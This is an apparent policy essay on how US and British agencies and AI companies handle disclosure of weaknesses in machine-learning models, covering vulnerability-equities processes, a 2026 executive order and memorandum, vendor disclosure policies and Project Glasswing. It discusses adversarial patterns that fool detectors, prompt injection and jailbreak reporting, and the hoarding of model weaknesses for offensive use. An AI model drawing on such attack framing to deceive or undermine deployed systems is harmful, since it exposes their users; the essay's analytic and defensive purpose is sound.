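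The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it takes in flaws that AI models have found, removes duplicates, and discloses them through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The order contains no procedure for withholding a flaw and does not mention flaws in the models themselves. It also creates a classified test for advanced AI models, which measures how well a model can hack, not how easily somebody can deceive it.

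Someone could still report a model's weakness to Gold Eagle, though the report might not get much attention. Jay Gazlay manages vulnerabilities at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run the clearinghouse. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that he expects hundreds of thousands of cases and thinks most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". He wants agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers demonstrably exploit. A painted pattern that hides a lorry from a port camera would probably meet neither condition until smugglers used it.

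The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated three days after the order, has more to do with deceiving models. Its definition of AI incident response covers recovery from adversarial attacks. It also requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to prevent adversaries from disabling or degrading the AI systems they depend on, which commits the government to repairing its own systems. The NSA and other agencies are to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, and the intelligence agencies are to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. These two tasks could lead the agencies to the same weakness, the first through testing the companies' models and the second through studying foreign ones.

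The memorandum's public text contains no rule on whether analysts who find a weakness in a Chinese model should tell an American company whose model shares it. Two models could share a weakness if both developers started from the same public weights. A disclosure rule could be in the classified annex, which was due by 3 September, or in other regulations. The government may also already treat a model as part of an information system covered by the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI, which officials will publish only "where appropriate".

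### Britain's exclusion for products "vulnerable by design"

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose in 2018. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, acknowledged in its announcement that the agency does not disclose every flaw it finds. GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if doing so has a clear and overriding benefit to national security, according to *The Equities Process*, a page from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of those powers. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that three bodies share the decisions and review them within 12 months. Flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC are exempt from this procedure, and the NCSC will disclose them, according to SecurityWeek. A university researcher can therefore report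 a weakness in a model to the NCSC without adding to the flaws that GCHQ keeps secret.

GCHQ also leaves out software that its supplier no longer supports or that is "vulnerable-by-design". In *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) quote GCHQ's reason, which is that there is "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software". They point out that similar logic could leave many machine-learning systems exposed without their users' knowledge. For instance, a developer who retrains a detector against one deceptive pattern usually leaves other patterns that still fool it.

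The reason for the exclusion is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't account for what attackers know. Suppose 1,000 roof patterns would deceive a port's detector and smugglers have found one. Retraining the detector against that pattern leaves 999 others, but it stops the smugglers until they find another, which may take months. Some weaknesses can also be removed individually. For example, the owner of a document store can delete a planted page. Excluding all machine learning would treat such faults the same as a general susceptibility to patterns.

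No public evidence shows that GCHQ reads its exclusion this broadly. It published the rule before language models were widely used, and the phrase may refer mainly to products whose makers never built in any security. But the wording allows the broad reading, and if GCHQ adopted it, outsiders would not find out, because a flaw excluded from the process would never come up for a decision.

### Whether to tell the users

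Lohn and Hoffman identify four ways in which weaknesses in machine learning tend to differ from software flaws. One is that they are harder to patch. In one competition to protect image classifiers, the winner's accuracy fell from 79% to 62% and it needed over a billion additional training images, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. A supplier that hears about such a weakness may reasonably decide to do nothing.

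Many systems therefore remain open to attacks that their makers know about. Lohn and Hoffman compare them to old Windows XP computers, whose owners have to accept the risk or stop using them. The owner of a machine-learning system is sometimes better off refusing a patch, because a defence against alterations that hide a tank may make it easier for an attacker to trigger false detections of tanks.

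A model that adapts to its owner's voice, face or network can acquire a weakness that no other copy has, so the supplier cannot tell from a version number which users are exposed. Demonstration attacks on machine-learning systems are less useful to criminals than those on ordinary software, because they often ignore obstacles such as changing light and extra sensors.

From these differences they conclude that whoever finds a weakness should tell users and their security staff as well as the supplier, and should provide a working attack so that users can test their own copies. Security staff sometimes keep a flaw secret because it cannot be patched, because few users would receive a patch, or because the software already has known faults that nobody has repaired. These reasons are much weaker if disclosure is meant to help users protect themselves. A port authority, for example, can add a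 weighbridge or post a guard even though it cannot retrain the detector in its cameras.

The advice is sound for most civilian systems, but it is riskier when an enemy's systems share the weakness. If hostile drones use the same detector as the port, a public warning also alerts the enemy. A private warning would not stay private for long. If a government told 200 port authorities and each had a 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%.

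Lohn and Hoffman's reassurance about demonstration attacks is also less convincing for some systems now than it was in March 2022, before companies began connecting language models to email, databases and other tools. Sharing a hidden instruction that such a system follows could help criminals far more than sharing a design for an adversarial patch that fails in poor light.

### What AI companies agree to hear

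A government or researcher who discloses a weakness needs someone to receive the report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They took the companies from nine categories of products listed by Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched each company's website and the main platforms that pay rewards for reported flaws.

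Piao and colleagues found that 96 of 264 companies (36%) had no established way to report a vulnerability, although two of these may have closed down. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The study classes 46 companies as "proactive" because they explain which reports about AI they accept. Another 115 have a policy that doesn't mention AI, and the remaining 103 either reject reports about AI or have no channel for them.

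The policies put adversarial examples in scope 80% of the time, compared with 90% for extracting a model, 71% for prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) and 27% for jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). Only 48 of the 264 companies mention AI risks at all, so the 80% cannot refer to the whole sample. At most, about 38 companies, or 15% of the sample, explicitly invite reports of adversarial examples.

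A company whose policy does not mention attacks on machine learning might still accept a report of a deceptive image as an ordinary security problem, particularly if the image let somebody past a login. However, inviting reports does not commit a company to repairs. Piao and colleagues recount that an earlier team told several suppliers about a way to mislead their language software with invisible changes to text, received little response, and found that most had not fixed it at the time. The sample comes from lists of commercial products, so it is weak evidence about defence contractors. The publisher of an open model can release new weights but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so there may be no supplier who can fix those copies.

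Companies disclose far more about the ordinary software around their models. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of those disclosed in 2026 were in programs that coordinate AI agents. Another 212 were in software that runs models and serves their answers, and nearly a quarter of these came from types of error that can let an intruder copy the model. Fixing such flaws makes white-box attacks harder, but the count is little evidence of how many companies disclose weaknesses in the weights.

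### When AI began finding software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic (2026) said the effort, Project Glasswing, was meant to secure critical software. The company claimed the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If intelligence agencies were secretly holding any of the same flaws, they stood to lose the use of them once suppliers issued patches.

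Little is public about their reaction. *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a person familiar with several agencies' thinking, who said they wanted secure code and also wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks. Another source said that NSA analysts had been chatting casually about the model. Neither source described an agency objecting to the repairs or hurrying to disclose flaws it already held. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, saw great potential for offensive operations but expected "a real equity conversation", because the United States would have to defend its own infrastructure against any flaws it exploited abroad.

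Later reports suggest that the NSA wanted to use the model. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the agency tested Mythos on flaws in Microsoft's products. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* recounts an anonymous source telling the Financial Times that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the agency adopt the model. The NSA worked with Mythos even though the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Testing a model that finds flaws is useful for both attack and defence, and the reports do not establish what the NSA did with anything it found.

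Glasswing also shows how a private company can take the disclosure decision away from the government. The VEP covers flaws that the government knows about and the public does not. Once a company reports the same flaw to its supplier, the board can no longer keep it secret. Better tools also make a rival more likely to find a flaw, which, in the stockpiling model of Moore and colleagues, lowers the value of keeping it. But the same tools can find new flaws to replace those lost. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change its process for retaining flaws because of the number AI is about to uncover.

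Disclosure has drawbacks in software too. Help Net Security describes a flaw that an AI agent found in a remote-access product. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups had done so within a week. Users who installed the patch quickly were safe. If the flaw had been in a model with no effective patch, attackers would have had much longer to exploit it.

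The comparison with models is therefore imperfect. Glasswing's partners could repair the flaws Mythos found, and each repair made a flaw useless to anyone who had kept it as a possible weapon. An automated search for patterns that deceive popular detectors would not neutralize a stockpile of such patterns as thoroughly, because a detector retrained on the published patterns might still miss a vehicle carrying a secret one. A civilian company also could not run such a search on a classified targeting model it had never seen. Private discoveries are thus less likely to force a government to disclose flaws in military AI than in web browsers.

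### Signs of stockpiling and signs of repair

American agencies are known to keep some software flaws for later use, according to Nextgov/FCW. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* reports that neither the American nor the British government admits to stockpiling in its published disclosure process. The same agencies would have similar reasons to keep flaws in machine-learning models, so a stockpile of these is plausible, but no public document appears to confirm it.

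DARPA's release of the GARD tools is evidence that the US government isn't trying to hide the whole subject, since it gave attackers and defenders a free library of methods. But GARD was unclassified research, and the VEP's charter exempts flaws found in such research from the board's decision. The release therefore doesn't show what officials do with a weakness that the NSA or a classified red team finds.

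The restrictions on SABER's findings are consistent with either a defensive or an offensive motive. A government would keep its vehicles' weaknesses secret until it had repaired them, and for longer if it meant to exploit the same weaknesses in foreign vehicles. MITRE's ATLAS does not show which motive applies, because its recent cases include no attack on a military model.

Internal records could separate these motives, particularly if they covered weaknesses that military and civilian models share.

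| Record | If the government is building a stockpile | If it is protecting a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to its own models | Possible, since it can fix them quietly | Soon after the discovery |
| Warning to the supplier or other users | None while the weakness remains useful | Once the government's own systems are safe |
| Distribution of the finding | Units that plan attacks | Developers and testers |
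| Reason for continued secrecy | The weakness works on a foreign target | The repair is unfinished |

A government may quietly repair its own models to protect them or to prepare to use the weakness against others, so whether it warns other users is better evidence of its intentions than the repair. Suppose a red team finds in January that a pattern deceives a detector used by both the army and civilian ports, and the army finishes retraining its copy in March. A warning to the ports in April would suggest that the government had delayed only to protect its own vehicles. If the ports had heard nothing by the following January, the board's reason for renewing the secrecy would matter. The board might say that the pattern is useful against foreign drones, or only that it has no useful advice for the ports.

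A single undisclosed weakness could be misleading, because an agreement with an ally might forbid disclosure or the supplier might have gone out of business. Totals would be more reliable. If the government had warned suppliers or users about 45 of 50 shared weaknesses within six months, it would be hard to accuse it of hoarding. If it had warned them about only five, its written reasons for withholding the other 45 would show whether officials wanted to use the weaknesses or had concluded that no patch would work.

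The government could publish such totals without describing any pattern. The charter already provides for an annual report with an unclassified summary, which could include a separate count of weaknesses in models. A count of zero would be ambiguous, because agencies might have found nothing or decided that models fall outside the process. Congress or an inspector general could find out which by comparing the count with the red teams' records. If SABER's teams had logged 40 new weaknesses in components that civilians also use and the board had considered none, someone other than the board would have decided what to do with them.
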